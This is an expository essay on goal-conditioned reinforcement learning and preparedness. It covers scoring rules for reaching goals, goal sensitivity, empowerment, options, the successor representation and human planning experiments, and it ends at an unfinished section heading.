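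To link people's preferences between rooms to their feelings of control, an experiment would have to ask them, before the coin appears, how much control they feel in each room and, separately, how likely they think they are to get the coin. *Explicit measures of sense of control are psychometrically robust* compared several response scales and found direct reports robust, so such ratings are usable. The rooms would also have to vary control independently of success, unlike the game used in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, where the two varied together.

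One could add a room in which a machine hands over the coin half the time, whatever anyone does, so that average success is 50%, as in Rooms A and B. If people rate their control there as high as in Room A, what they call control is largely an expectation of success. If the machine then handed over the coin 60% of the time, a person who wanted gold should move to its room. Someone who moved but still reported more control in Room A would show that people can prefer one room while feeling more in control in another.

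The same experiment could estimate ℓ twice for each person, once from their choices and once from their ratings, preferably on different days so that people don't adjust their ratings to justify their choices. It should also vary whether the participant or the experimenter takes the final action. Readiness, as Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz calculate it, is the same in both cases if both people would pick the best action, but the feeling of control may differ.

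## Reaching any goal over many steps

In the gold game, a single action decides whether the coin is collected. Most tasks take several actions, so "reaching the goal" can mean arriving before a deadline, being there at a set time, or getting there and staying. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that these meanings can require different behaviour in the same place, so an agent that prepares for the wrong one may fail the task it is later given.

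### One policy for every goal

Their setting is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to reach many goals. The agent chooses actions using a goal-conditioned policy, which gives the probability $\pi_g(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. In Room 1 of the warehouse, such a policy lets the agent take the left lift for a parcel in A and the right lift for a parcel in B.

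Let $J(s, g, \pi_{g'})$ be the score of an agent that starts in $s$ and pursues $g'$ while the reward is at $g$. Normally the two goals are the same. The agent's performance is its average score over $N$ equally likely goals:

$$J(s, \pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} J(s, g, \pi_g)$$

This extends the average success rate of the one-step rooms to an agent that has more than one step and whose policy doesn't have to be the best one.

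Sharing a policy between goals lets the agent learn from its failures. An agent that aims for A and ends up in C has still found a way to C. The simplest version of a training method called hindsight experience replay takes a run of $K$ steps and replaces the original goal with the state where the run ended, so that the run becomes an example of success.

### Three meanings of reaching a goal

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an attempt. A persistent goal stays where it is and pays for every step the agent spends there, like a warm spot by a stove. Exact timing pays only if the agent is at the goal at step $K$, as when a passenger has to be on the platform at the moment the train stops. An opportunity window pays once, when the agent first arrives, provided that it arrives within $K$ steps. A parcel in a store that is about to close is an example. The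 scores are

$$J_{\text{persistent}} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} P(S_t = g)$$

$$J_{\text{exact}} = P(S_K = g)$$

$$J_{\text{window}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-1}\,\mathbf{1}(T \le K)\right]$$

where $S_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, $T$ is the first step at which the agent is at the goal, and $\mathbf{1}(T \le K)$ is 1 if it arrives in time and 0 otherwise.

The score for a persistent goal is its state occupancy, the share of discounted future time the agent spends there. Many recent methods rely on this. For example, *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) computes a goal's value by dividing its occupancy by $1-\gamma$.

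### A river crossing

A hiker wants to reach a hut on the far bank of a river. A path over a bridge gets her there safely in three steps. She could also jump from where she is, which works 8% of the time, or walk one step to a narrower place and jump from there, which works 10% of the time. The attempt is over if she falls in, and she stays at the hut once she reaches it.

With a discount of 0.5 and a limit of two steps, her options score as follows.

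| Behaviour | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |
| Jump now | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.05 |

Each scoring rule favours a different behaviour. If the goal is persistent, the bridge delays the reward by two steps, which reduces it to a quarter, but this is still better than a small chance of a larger reward. With exact timing, the bridge is useless because the hiker is still on it at step 2. She should take the better jump, since arriving early has no advantage. Under the window rule, the later jump is more likely to work, but the delay halves its reward.

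The conflict persists for any discount $\gamma$ between about 0.28 and 0.8. Below that range, the hiker is so impatient that she jumps at once even for a persistent goal. Above it, she is patient enough to prefer the later jump in the window. A longer deadline also removes the conflict. With three steps and the same discount of 0.5, the bridge is best under all three rules.

Preparing for the wrong rule can therefore lead to poor scores. A hiker who has learned to take the bridge scores zero under both rules when the deadline is two steps. The same problem can arise when researchers train a program under one rule and test it under another. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues point out that many training methods are tied to a particular rule, often implicitly. Relabelling each run with its final state favours exact timing, whereas the Goal GAN method uses the probability of reaching a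 goal within $K$ steps, which suits the window rule.

With a persistent goal, the future looks the same at every step, so the best action depends only on the state and the goal. Methods built for persistent goals often rely on this. With a deadline, the best action also depends on the time left. For example, a hiker at the narrow place should jump if she has one step left, but walk on over the bridge if she has two. These methods therefore need substantial changes before they work with deadlines.

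### When the three agree

With one step, all three rules give the same score, so the results about the rooms hold for each rule. Over more steps, the rules agree under certain conditions.

If the outcome of every action is certain, the shortest route is best both for a persistent goal and for a window of any length. It may not be best if the agent must be at the goal at an exact step. If the stores have lifts back to the rooms, an agent that takes the left lift from Room 1 is in A after one step and back in the room after two. It succeeds in a two-step window, but it isn't in A at step 2.

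An agent that could wait in A would succeed under both rules. If the agent can wait in any state and the window doesn't discount late arrivals, the best score is the same under exact timing and the window. An agent that is at the goal at step $K$ has reached it within the window, and an agent that gets there earlier can wait there until step $K$. The hiker can stay at the hut, so without discounting she should choose the later jump under the window too.

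A window that never closes leads to the same best policy as a persistent goal, among policies that don't use a clock. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues show this by splitting the agent's future into a first trip to the goal and the return trips that follow:

$$J_{\text{persistent}}(s,g) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,J_{\text{window}}(s,g)}{1-\gamma\,J_{\text{window}}(g,g)}$$

where $J_{\text{window}}(g,g)$ is the score for getting back to the goal after starting there. The agent that shuttles between Room 1 and A reaches A in one step, which scores 1, and returns to it in two, which scores 0.9 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. The formula gives $0.1/(1-0.81)$, or 0.526, which is the occupancy of A calculated earlier. A policy that makes every trip as well as possible makes both window scores as large as possible, and therefore the persistent score too.

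Exact timing is also equivalent to a persistent goal if the agent doesn't know the deadline and the deadline has a $1-\gamma$ chance of falling at each step. Occupancy is the probability that the agent is at the goal when this random deadline falls, so the two scores are equal for every policy.

Researchers don't always keep these aims apart. According to *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), they commonly interpret the value an agent learns for a goal either as a distance, ending the run when the agent arrives, or as a probability of being at the goal in future, letting the run continue. *GCHR* (2025) makes arrival permanent, which removes the difference between a persistent goal and an endless window. The stated aim of *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) is to reach the goal in the fewest steps, but its method uses discounted occupancy.

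Minimising the number of steps to a goal also maximises occupancy if actions have deterministic outcomes, but otherwise the two aims can conflict. Consider one route that always takes three steps and another that takes either one or six with equal probability, an average of 3.5. With a discount of 0.5 and a goal where the agent can stay, the fixed route scores 0.25 and the variable route 0.52, because arriving in one step instead of three adds more to the score than arriving in six subtracts. With a discount of 0.99, the fixed route is slightly better, at 0.980 against 0.975. Maximising occupancy therefore approximates minimising the average time only when the discount is close to 1.

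### Goal sensitivity

Whatever the scoring rule, an agent that can reach many goals must behave differently depending on the goal. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues measure this by goal sensitivity, which is how much better an agent does when it pursues the rewarded goal than when it pursues a randomly chosen one:

$$\mathcal{C}(s,\pi) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{g'}\Big[\,J(s,g,\pi_g) - J(s,g,\pi_{g'})\,\Big]$$

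The first term averages to the agent's performance. The second averages to a baseline, which is the score the agent would get by pursuing a goal drawn at random without knowing where the reward is. Performance therefore always equals goal sensitivity plus this baseline.

For persistent goals and exact timing, the baseline is the same for every agent. Take any fixed behaviour and add up its scores for all $N$ possible goals. At step $K$ the agent is in exactly one state, so its exact-timing scores add up to 1. Its persistent scores also add up to 1, because they are shares of its time. Any behaviour therefore scores $1/N$ on average for a random goal, and

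$$J(s,\pi) = \mathcal{C}(s,\pi) + \frac{1}{N}$$

Since $1/N$ is a constant, a policy is optimal exactly when it maximizes goal sensitivity. An agent choosing where to wait can likewise rank states by either quantity.

In an opportunity window, one run can pass through several possible goals, so the scores of a fixed behaviour can add up to more than 1. The baseline then depends on the policy. But it can't be less than $J/N$, because one time in $N$ the random goal happens to be the right one. Subtracting this from performance gives a lower bound:

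$$J(s,\pi) \ge \frac{N}{N-1}\,\mathcal{C}(s,\pi)$$

The two sides are equal only if the agent never scores at one goal while pursuing another.

The highest sensitivity no longer guarantees the highest performance. For example, suppose a boat starts at a dock, with a two-step window and no discount. It can stay at the dock, drift into a marsh or sail to a near island. From the near island it can stay or go on to a far island. It can also try to cross directly from the dock to the far island, which works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it in the marsh. It can't leave the marsh or the far island. All four places are equally likely to be the goal.

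A boat that reaches the far island via the near one always succeeds, so its performance is 1. But on the way it visits a place that might have been the goal, which raises the baseline to 5/16 and leaves a sensitivity of 0.69. Crossing directly lowers performance to 0.975 but raises sensitivity to 0.725, the highest value possible here. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that maximising sensitivity lowers performance by at most $1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\mathcal{C}^*$, where $\mathcal{C}^*$ is the highest possible sensitivity. For the boat, this limit is 0.033 and the actual loss is 0.025.

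Stopping at the near island doesn't make the boat on the indirect route any less prepared. Performance is therefore the better measure of readiness for tasks with a window, and sensitivity measures only the part of performance that depends on knowing the goal.

### What the environment gives and what the agent adds

The maximum $\mathcal{C}^*(s)$ is the controllability of the state, since it depends only on the environment and the scoring rule. A particular policy's sensitivity is that agent's own degree of control, so a sensitivity of zero can mean either that the state is uncontrollable or that the agent ignores its goal.

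With the four stores as goals, the controllability of Room 1 is 1/4. Suppose a half-trained agent there takes the correct lift, left for A and right for B, four times in five. Its success rate is 40%, so its sensitivity is 0.15, or 60% of the room's maximum. Training could raise its sensitivity to 0.25, but to go higher the agent would have to wait somewhere else.

Sensitivity can also be negative. An agent that has learned the lifts the wrong way round goes to B whenever the parcel is in A, and to A whenever it is in B. It never succeeds, so its sensitivity is −1/4. Yet an onlooker who sees where the agent ends up could learn just as much about its goal as if it always got the lifts right.

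*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. Changing which goal leads to which behaviour does not change how much outcomes reveal about goals, but it can reduce the chance of reaching each goal to zero. In the paper's example with two goals, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time reveals 0.9 bits about its goal, and an agent that never succeeds because its controls are swapped reveals the same amount.

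Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues call a policy consistent if aiming for a goal always reaches it at least as well as aiming for any other goal would. A consistent policy never has negative sensitivity. An agent with a fixed set of behaviours can always become consistent by assigning each goal the behaviour that reaches it best from the current state. The confused agent in Room 1 would only have to swap the lifts, without learning any new behaviour.

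### The exact link to empowerment

In the one-step rooms, when no action is noisy, empowerment ranks states in the same order as average success. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this holds over any number of steps if success means reaching the goal at an exact time.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of $K$ actions leads to one particular state. Let $M$ be the number of different states in which these sequences can end. If the goal is one of them, the agent can choose a suitable sequence and be there at step $K$ with certainty. If it isn't, the agent has no chance. The best possible performance is therefore $M/N$. Subtracting the baseline of $1/N$ gives

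$$\mathcal{C}^*(s) = \frac{M-1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = 1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*(s)$$

Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, here $\log_2 M$. Hence

$$\mathcal{E}_K(s) = \log_2\big(1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*(s)\big)$$

The formula can be checked in a world of nine states where the agent can be in any of four at step $K$. The agent's best performance is 4/9, so its controllability is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3. The formula then gives $\log_2(1 + 9 \times 1/3) = \log_2 4 = 2$ bits, which is the empowerment of an agent that can choose among four end states.

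Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of individual states but can change the ranking of gambles. Suppose the agent can either wait in a place from which it can reach four states, or let a coin toss send it to a place from which it can reach either eight states or one. The coin toss gives a higher average success rate (50% against 44%) but lower average empowerment (1.5 bits against 2). An agent that maximises expected empowerment would therefore reject the coin toss despite its higher chance of success, even if the agent's own actions are perfectly reliable.

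The formula also depends on exact timing. On a large square grid where the agent must move one cell at every step, it can be in any of 9 cells after exactly two steps, including the one it started from. If cells reached at any point within the two steps count, the total is 13, because the four neighbouring cells are included. With a persistent goal, a distant cell counts for less than a near one, so controllability is no longer a simple count of states.

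### What noise changes

When actions are noisy, the formula becomes an upper limit, at least for the original kind of empowerment, in which the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. To see why, treat each sequence as one long action. The one-step argument then shows that $2^{\mathcal{E}_K}$ can't exceed the sum, over all states, of the highest probability with which any sequence leads there. A policy that reacts to what happens can only raise those probabilities, so

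$$\mathcal{E}_K(s) \le \log_2\big(1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*(s)\big)$$

Being told the goal can raise the agent's success rate from $1/N$ to its best performance, a factor of $1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*$. When each of the two actions reaches its own target 80% of the time and the other's target otherwise, this factor is 1.6. Its logarithm is 0.68 bits, whereas the empowerment is 0.28 bits.

The same gap appears in research on secrecy. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) ask how much an eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret improves when they observe a signal that depends on it. The largest factor by which that chance can increase has the same mathematical form, with the secret in place of the action and the signal in place of the next state. They prove that the logarithm of this factor is at least the channel capacity and can be any number of times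 larger. If the two actions hit their targets only 55% of the time, the logarithm is 0.14 bits and the capacity is 0.007 bits, about a nineteenth as much.

Empowerment differs from readiness because it is a channel capacity, which counts only the messages that a receiver could reconstruct reliably. Readiness is more like guessing, where a guess can be worth making even if it is often wrong. An agent with one attempt at a goal benefits from a 55% chance of reaching it, although that chance adds almost nothing to its empowerment.

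Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a large gap between the two measures in simulations of 50,000 randomly generated one-step states. Each state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of which were goals. Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, while the mean of $\log_2(1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*)$ was 1.228. The measures had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.58, so they ordered about four out of five pairs of states the same way. This agreement is useful, but an agent that relied on empowerment would still often choose the worse of two states. The gap may be larger or smaller in real environments.

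The gap also affects researchers who use goal-reaching to estimate empowerment. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the link between goal-reaching and empowerment, and *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) builds on it by training goal-conditioned policies to raise a lower bound on empowerment. But *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) notes that the bound becomes loose if noise prevents the agent from reaching particular states consistently, as in Room B.

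When there is noise, the agent's ability to react also matters over several steps. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) shows this in a grid where an agent following a fixed sequence of actions is more likely to be sent back the longer the sequence is. The centre of the grid seems to have little empowerment when empowerment is measured with fixed sequences, so an agent would prefer a corridor in the corner. With policies that react, the centre's empowerment grows with the square of the number of steps.

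If the agent is allowed to react, using ordinary mutual information can lead to the opposite error, because actions that merely react to chance can count as influence, as with the agent that copied a random lamp. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues use this measure in their general definition of empowerment. The exact formula is unaffected in a deterministic world, where there is nothing random to react to.

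### Which goals count

Like the one-step counts, all these results assume a finite number of states, each of which is a possible goal. The link to empowerment depends on this assumption even without noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far the link can fail when only some outcomes matter. In their example, a person has three steps to reach one of four possible goals, and a robot decides which controls work. The robot can give the person either a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or controls that can reach any of the four.

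With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, they can reach one of the four goals at step 1, 2 or 3, or never, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches, and the person would never reach any goal. One remedy is to count only differences that matter to some goal, but that requires knowing what the goals might be about.

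Unequal goal probabilities also weaken the link between control and success, because luck then contributes more in some places than in others. If 70% of parcels turn up in A and 10% in each of the other stores, an agent in Room 3, where both lifts go to A, succeeds 70% of the time with a sensitivity of zero. In a room with one lift to B and one to C, it would have a sensitivity of 0.1 but succeed only 20% of the time. For persistent goals and exact timing, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a policy chosen for its sensitivity falls short of the best performance by at most the difference between the highest and lowest goal probabilities. In this example the limit is 0.6, which is a weak guarantee.

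In continuous spaces, the score for a persistent goal becomes a probability density. If the goal is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of volume $V$ that the agent never leaves, the baseline is $1/V$ instead of $1/N$. A density has no upper limit, so controllability would be infinite at every place from which the agent could reach any point and stop exactly on it. Comparing such places requires some noise or a tolerance around each goal, as it does with empowerment. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues expect their account of control to extend to continuous spaces under suitable conditions, but they have proved it only for finite ones.

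## Options and predictive maps: behaviour prepared before the task is known

An agent with the best possible score at reaching goals knows what to do as soon as it is given the goal. A real agent has to find the right behaviour by planning or trial and error, which in a large environment can take longer than carrying it out. It can do part of this work in advance, either by practising pieces of behaviour that many tasks share or by learning where its behaviour leads and adding the rewards once the task is known.

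### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a reusable course of behaviour an option. It has three parts: the set of states where the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose among actions and longer options in the same way.

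None of the three parts needs a reward, so an agent can prepare an option before it has a task. To plan with the option, it also needs to know where the option ends and how long it takes. Sutton and colleagues combine the two in one number for each possible end state:

$$p^{o}(s' \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P(\text{option } o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s)$$

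If an option always reaches a door in seven steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this number is $0.9^7$, or 0.478. Suppose the goal has a value of 1 and lies four steps beyond the door, so the door is worth $0.9^4$, or 0.656. The starting point is then worth $0.478 \times 0.656 = 0.314$, which the agent computes with one multiplication, without working through the seven steps.

### Counting the work in two rooms

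In one example, two rooms of 5×5 cells are joined by a single door cell between the middles of their facing walls. The agent is in the left room and can move up, down, left or right without error. In each round of a standard planning method, the agent checks every choice in every cell and updates the cell's value. When each choice is a single move, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round.

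The farthest cells in the left room are seven steps from the door, and the cells in the right room are 4.2 steps from it on average. When the goal is in the right room, it therefore takes an average of 11.2 rounds to assign a value to every cell in the left room. With four moves to check per cell in each round, that is an average of 44.8 checks per cell.

The agent can also be given an option, "go to the door", that it can start anywhere in the left room. Once the door has a value, every cell in the left room gets one in the next round. The average falls to 5.2 rounds, or 26 checks per cell, since each round now checks five choices. Computing the option takes seven rounds, or 28 checks per cell, so the total number of checks is lower from the second goal on.

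The same option adds work when the goal is in the left room. Planning takes 6.4 rounds with or without it, but the fifth choice raises the number of checks from 25.6 to 32. The option therefore saves work on average only if more than about a quarter of the goals are in the other room.

An option for going to a far corner of the left room doesn't help with any goal in the right room. With it, planning still takes 11.2 rounds, but the work rises from 44.8 to 56 checks per cell. An agent that learns by trial and error is hindered more, because when it stands beside the door, one random choice in five sends it six steps back to the corner.

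Sutton and colleagues ran a larger version with four rooms, where moves failed a third of the time and the agent had options for walking to each exit. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds of planning gave every cell an accurate value. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent also needed single moves, because the options led only to doorways. It still had a close approximation of every cell's value by the fourth round. With single moves alone, it would have valued only the cells within three steps of the goal by then.

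Finishing every option can also be wasteful. Sutton and colleagues therefore let the agent compare, at each step, the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again. They prove that an agent that stops whenever choosing again has the higher value does at least as well as one that finishes every option.

### The best options for a range of tasks

Whether an option helps depends on the tasks the agent faces. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) ask which options are best for an agent that will face a known set of tasks in an unpredictable order. They score a set of options by the probability that an agent with those options would solve every task if its policies were filled in at random. The highest-scoring set also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts the agent needs to discover a solution by trial and error.

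For example, suppose two tasks each require an agent to choose the correct one of three exits at each of four junctions, and the first three correct choices are the same in both tasks. Without options, a random policy solves one task with probability 1/81 and both with probability 1/6,561. A random option covering the three shared junctions is correct with probability 1/27, but the agent has to find it only once. In each task, the agent then picks the option from four choices at the first junction and the correct exit from three at the last with probability 1/12. The probability of solving both tasks is now $1/(27 \times 12 \times 12)$, or 1/3,888. With only one task, the option would lower the probability of success from 1/81 to 1/324.

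*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* describes this criterion as choosing subtasks that give solutions short descriptions. Specifying the two solutions takes 12.7 bits junction by junction and 11.9 bits with the option.

If every pair of places is equally likely to be the start and the goal, the best options tend to lead to bottlenecks, the narrow links between densely connected regions. Solway and colleagues simulated this in a grid of rooms. An agent with options for reaching the doorways learned the shortest route much faster than an agent without options. An agent with options for reaching corners learned much more slowly than both.

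They then tested whether people find the same bottlenecks. In the first experiment, 40 people learned which of ten places in a town were next to each other, without seeing a map. Each place had three neighbours, and a single link joined the two halves of the town. Before making deliveries between random places, people chose where to put a bus stop, which they could later reach in one step from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, they picked the two places at the bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others.

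This choice is made in readiness for unannounced goals, but it doesn't require dividing the town into regions. The two bottleneck places are also the most central, at an average of 1.9 steps from the others, compared with at least 2.3 for any other place, so someone looking only for a central site would have made the same choice.

Two further experiments used a town with 19 places and no bus stop. In one, ten people were asked to name places on the shortest route across town, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people judged whether a place lay on a route, and they were quicker when that place was the bottleneck. But every route across town passes through the bottleneck, so it is an easy answer even for someone who plans step by step.

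The fourth experiment is better evidence for planning by regions. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three posts under rules about which disk can go on top of which. The best options divide the puzzle's positions into three regions, one for each post the largest disk can be on. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and seven mostly chose the other.

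### Regions that come from practice

A planner that divides its map into regions can first find a route between regions and then work out only the steps to the next region. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) gives an idealised example with a billion states. With nine levels of nested regions, finding the first steps takes on the order of 19 units of time and memory instead of a billion. However, the planner ignores most links between regions, so it can miss a shortcut.

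Tomov and colleagues propose that people infer regions from three kinds of evidence: which places have many links to each other, which occur in the same tasks, and which give similar rewards. To separate the effect of tasks from that of layout, they used an underground line with ten stations in a ring, which has no bottleneck. They had 87 people practise travelling from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, along with random trips. This practice should lead people to divide the ring into stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10.

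Participants then had to travel from station 6 to station 1, which takes five stops in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one region boundary, and the route through station 7 crosses two. Of the 87 participants, 58 set off towards station 5.

A simpler explanation is that people had come to associate stations 5 and 6 because they had often gone from 5 to 6 during practice. In another experiment, Tomov and colleagues gave 127 people practice that should lead them to place both 5 and 7 in different regions from 6, but with fewer boundaries on the route through 7. By the end, 75 of them set off towards 7. The preference reversed after people practised the original trips. The shift towards 7 was only just statistically significant, but an association between 5 and 6 doesn't explain it.

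Preparation of this kind can make people worse at a new task. When Tomov and colleagues removed station 10, the route through station 7 became one stop shorter than the route through station 5. After similar practice, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route. Showing people the whole map reduced the error, but 44% of 119 people still took the longer route after this practice, compared with 23% and 25% in two groups that had practised only random trips.

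Solway and colleagues' definition allows for any set of tasks, so it could in principle explain why practice matters, although they tested it only with all pairs of places equally likely. An effect of rewards is harder to explain as efficient planning. In a later experiment by Tomov and colleagues, stations in the same part of the ring always paid the same amount, and 102 of 174 people (59%) chose the route that crossed fewer boundaries between parts that paid different amounts, even though the payments did not affect which route was shortest. However, this was the weakest preference they found between equally long routes.

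### A table of future visits

Options store what to do. An agent can also store where it will go, in a table that Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as the successor representation. Each row stands for a starting state, and each column for a state the agent may visit later. An entry is the expected number of visits under the agent's current policy, with later visits counting for less:

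$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(S_t = s') \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

A row contains the same information as the state occupancy of the policy, except that it counts visits instead of shares of time and includes the starting moment. To get the value of a state for any reward function $r$, the agent multiplies each entry in the row by the reward in that state and adds up the results:

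$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\, r(s')$$

Suppose a hall leads to a kitchen and a garden, and an agent that enters either one stays there. The agent's policy is always to go to the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.5, the table is as follows.

| Starting place | Visits to the hall | Visits to the kitchen | Visits to the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 0 |
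| Garden | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the reward per step is 4 in the kitchen and 1 in the garden, the hall has a value of $1 \times 4 + 0 \times 1 = 4$. If the kitchen's reward falls to 2, the agent can calculate the hall's new value of 2 without walking through the house again.

The table can undervalue a place when the new rewards call for a different policy. Suppose the kitchen's reward stays at 4 and the garden's rises to 10. The table gives the hall a value of 4, because its row has no visits to the garden, but an agent in the hall could earn 10 by going there. An agent already in the hall can avoid the mistake by looking one step ahead, since the table correctly gives the garden a value of 20 and the kitchen 8. But an agent still deciding where to wait would reject the hall in favour of any place worth more than 4.

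A change in the layout causes another error. Suppose the original payments of 4 and 1 apply, but anyone who enters the kitchen now has to move on to the garden after one step. The hall is then worth 2.5. If the agent discovers the change while in the kitchen, it corrects the kitchen's row but not the hall's, so it still values the hall at 4.

### Changing the task after people have learned it

Researchers can use these errors to test whether people rely on such a table. A model-based planner, which works out consequences one step at a time, should adapt to changes in both rewards and layout. A model-free learner stores only the values of its choices, so it should adapt to neither change until it has gone through the whole sequence again.

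*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test in which people see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the two rewards or the two final pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures. Both swaps reverse which opening picture is better, but someone who relies on a table of future visits should change their choice only after the reward swap.

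In two studies, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences (*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*). This fits a table of future visits better than either pure alternative. But Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* that people in these experiments could often adapt even when a large new reward appeared at an end state they had previously avoided. A table for their old policy, like the one for the hall, would have led them to make the wrong first choice.

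In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. Participants had 24 trials to learn the best of four paths through ten states. They then spent nine trials in the later part of the environment, where rewards or connections had changed, before choosing again from the start.

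Standard model-based planning, model-free learning and a mixture of the two all failed to explain the choices. The best candidate was a table of future visits for an agent that moves at random. In the house, this agent enters the kitchen and the garden equally often, so the hall's row contains half a visit to each. With payments of 4 and 10, the hall is worth 7, which is closer to the correct value of 10 than the old table's 4.

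High-risk drinkers didn't use this strategy more or less than the others, but both groups seemed to rely on it less in the bar. Musial and colleagues couldn't rule out a model-based planner that learns about rewards faster than about connections. In their simulations, a standard successor representation produced the expected pattern only if it heavily discounted the future, so the pattern is an imperfect test.

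Other results favour the older theories. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* compared models of how people learned a maze within arm's reach. Mixtures of model-based and model-free learning explained their choices better than two versions of the successor representation did. People may use different strategies for different tasks, so none of these experiments shows how people prepare in general.

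### A map for any goal

A table for random movement doesn't leave out the garden, but it averages where the agent should maximise. If the kitchen cost 10 and the garden paid 10, it would value the hall at 0, although the agent could simply go to the garden. Piray and Daw's remedy, which builds on earlier work in control engineering, keeps a fixed default policy, such as moving at random, and charges the agent for departing from it. The charge at each step is

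$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^d) = \sum_{s'} \pi(s' \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\pi^d(s' \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities with which the agent chooses its next state and $\pi^d$ gives the default probabilities. The charge is zero if the agent follows the default and grows as the two differ.

This charge makes the mathematics much easier. Finding the best policy normally means choosing the best action at every state, and each choice depends on the later ones. With the charge, the best values follow from one matrix calculation:

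$$e^{v^*} = M P\, e^{r}$$

Here $v^*$ lists the best values after subtracting the penalties, $r$ lists the rewards at the end states, and $P$ contains the probabilities of moving from every other state to each end state. The table $M$, called the default representation, measures how close the states are to each other under the default policy. It doesn't depend on the goals, so the agent can compute it once and reuse it when the goals change.

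To apply this to the hall, treat the two courses open to the agent as end states worth 4 and 10, each with a default probability of one half. The hall is then worth

$$v^* = \ln\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{10}\right) = 9.31$$

The value is below 10 almost entirely because of the penalty for choosing the garden nearly every time instead of half the time. If the rewards are −10 and 10, the value is still 9.31, whereas the average is 0.

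The result is closer to the maximum when the rewards are larger relative to the penalty. With rewards of 0.4 and 1, the hall is worth 0.74, close to the average of 0.70, and the agent chooses the garden only 65% of the time. Piray and Daw use this to explain why people have habits that they can overcome when enough is at stake.

In simulations, the method found near-optimal paths through a decision tree with seven levels. In a 10×10 maze, a single default representation was enough to find the shortest path between any two places. A new wall changes this representation, but the agent can add a correction for the wall instead of recomputing the representation from scratch.

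Some evidence also points to such a stable map in the brain. Grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, changed their pattern when researchers added walls to an open space that forced rats to run back and forth. When rats learned to run the same course without walls, the pattern stayed much as it was in the open space. A table for the rats' current policy should have changed in both cases. The recordings fit a map that doesn't depend on behaviour, but they don't show that rats use it to plan.

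The method assumes that the agent can choose its next state. When outcomes are random, Piray and Daw first plan as if this were true and then look for the actions that come closest to the plan. This approximation can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, every action in a certain state leads to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The state is worth 0, but the method values it as if the agent could ensure the gain, and so ranks it above a better state.

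### What the agent brings and what the state allows

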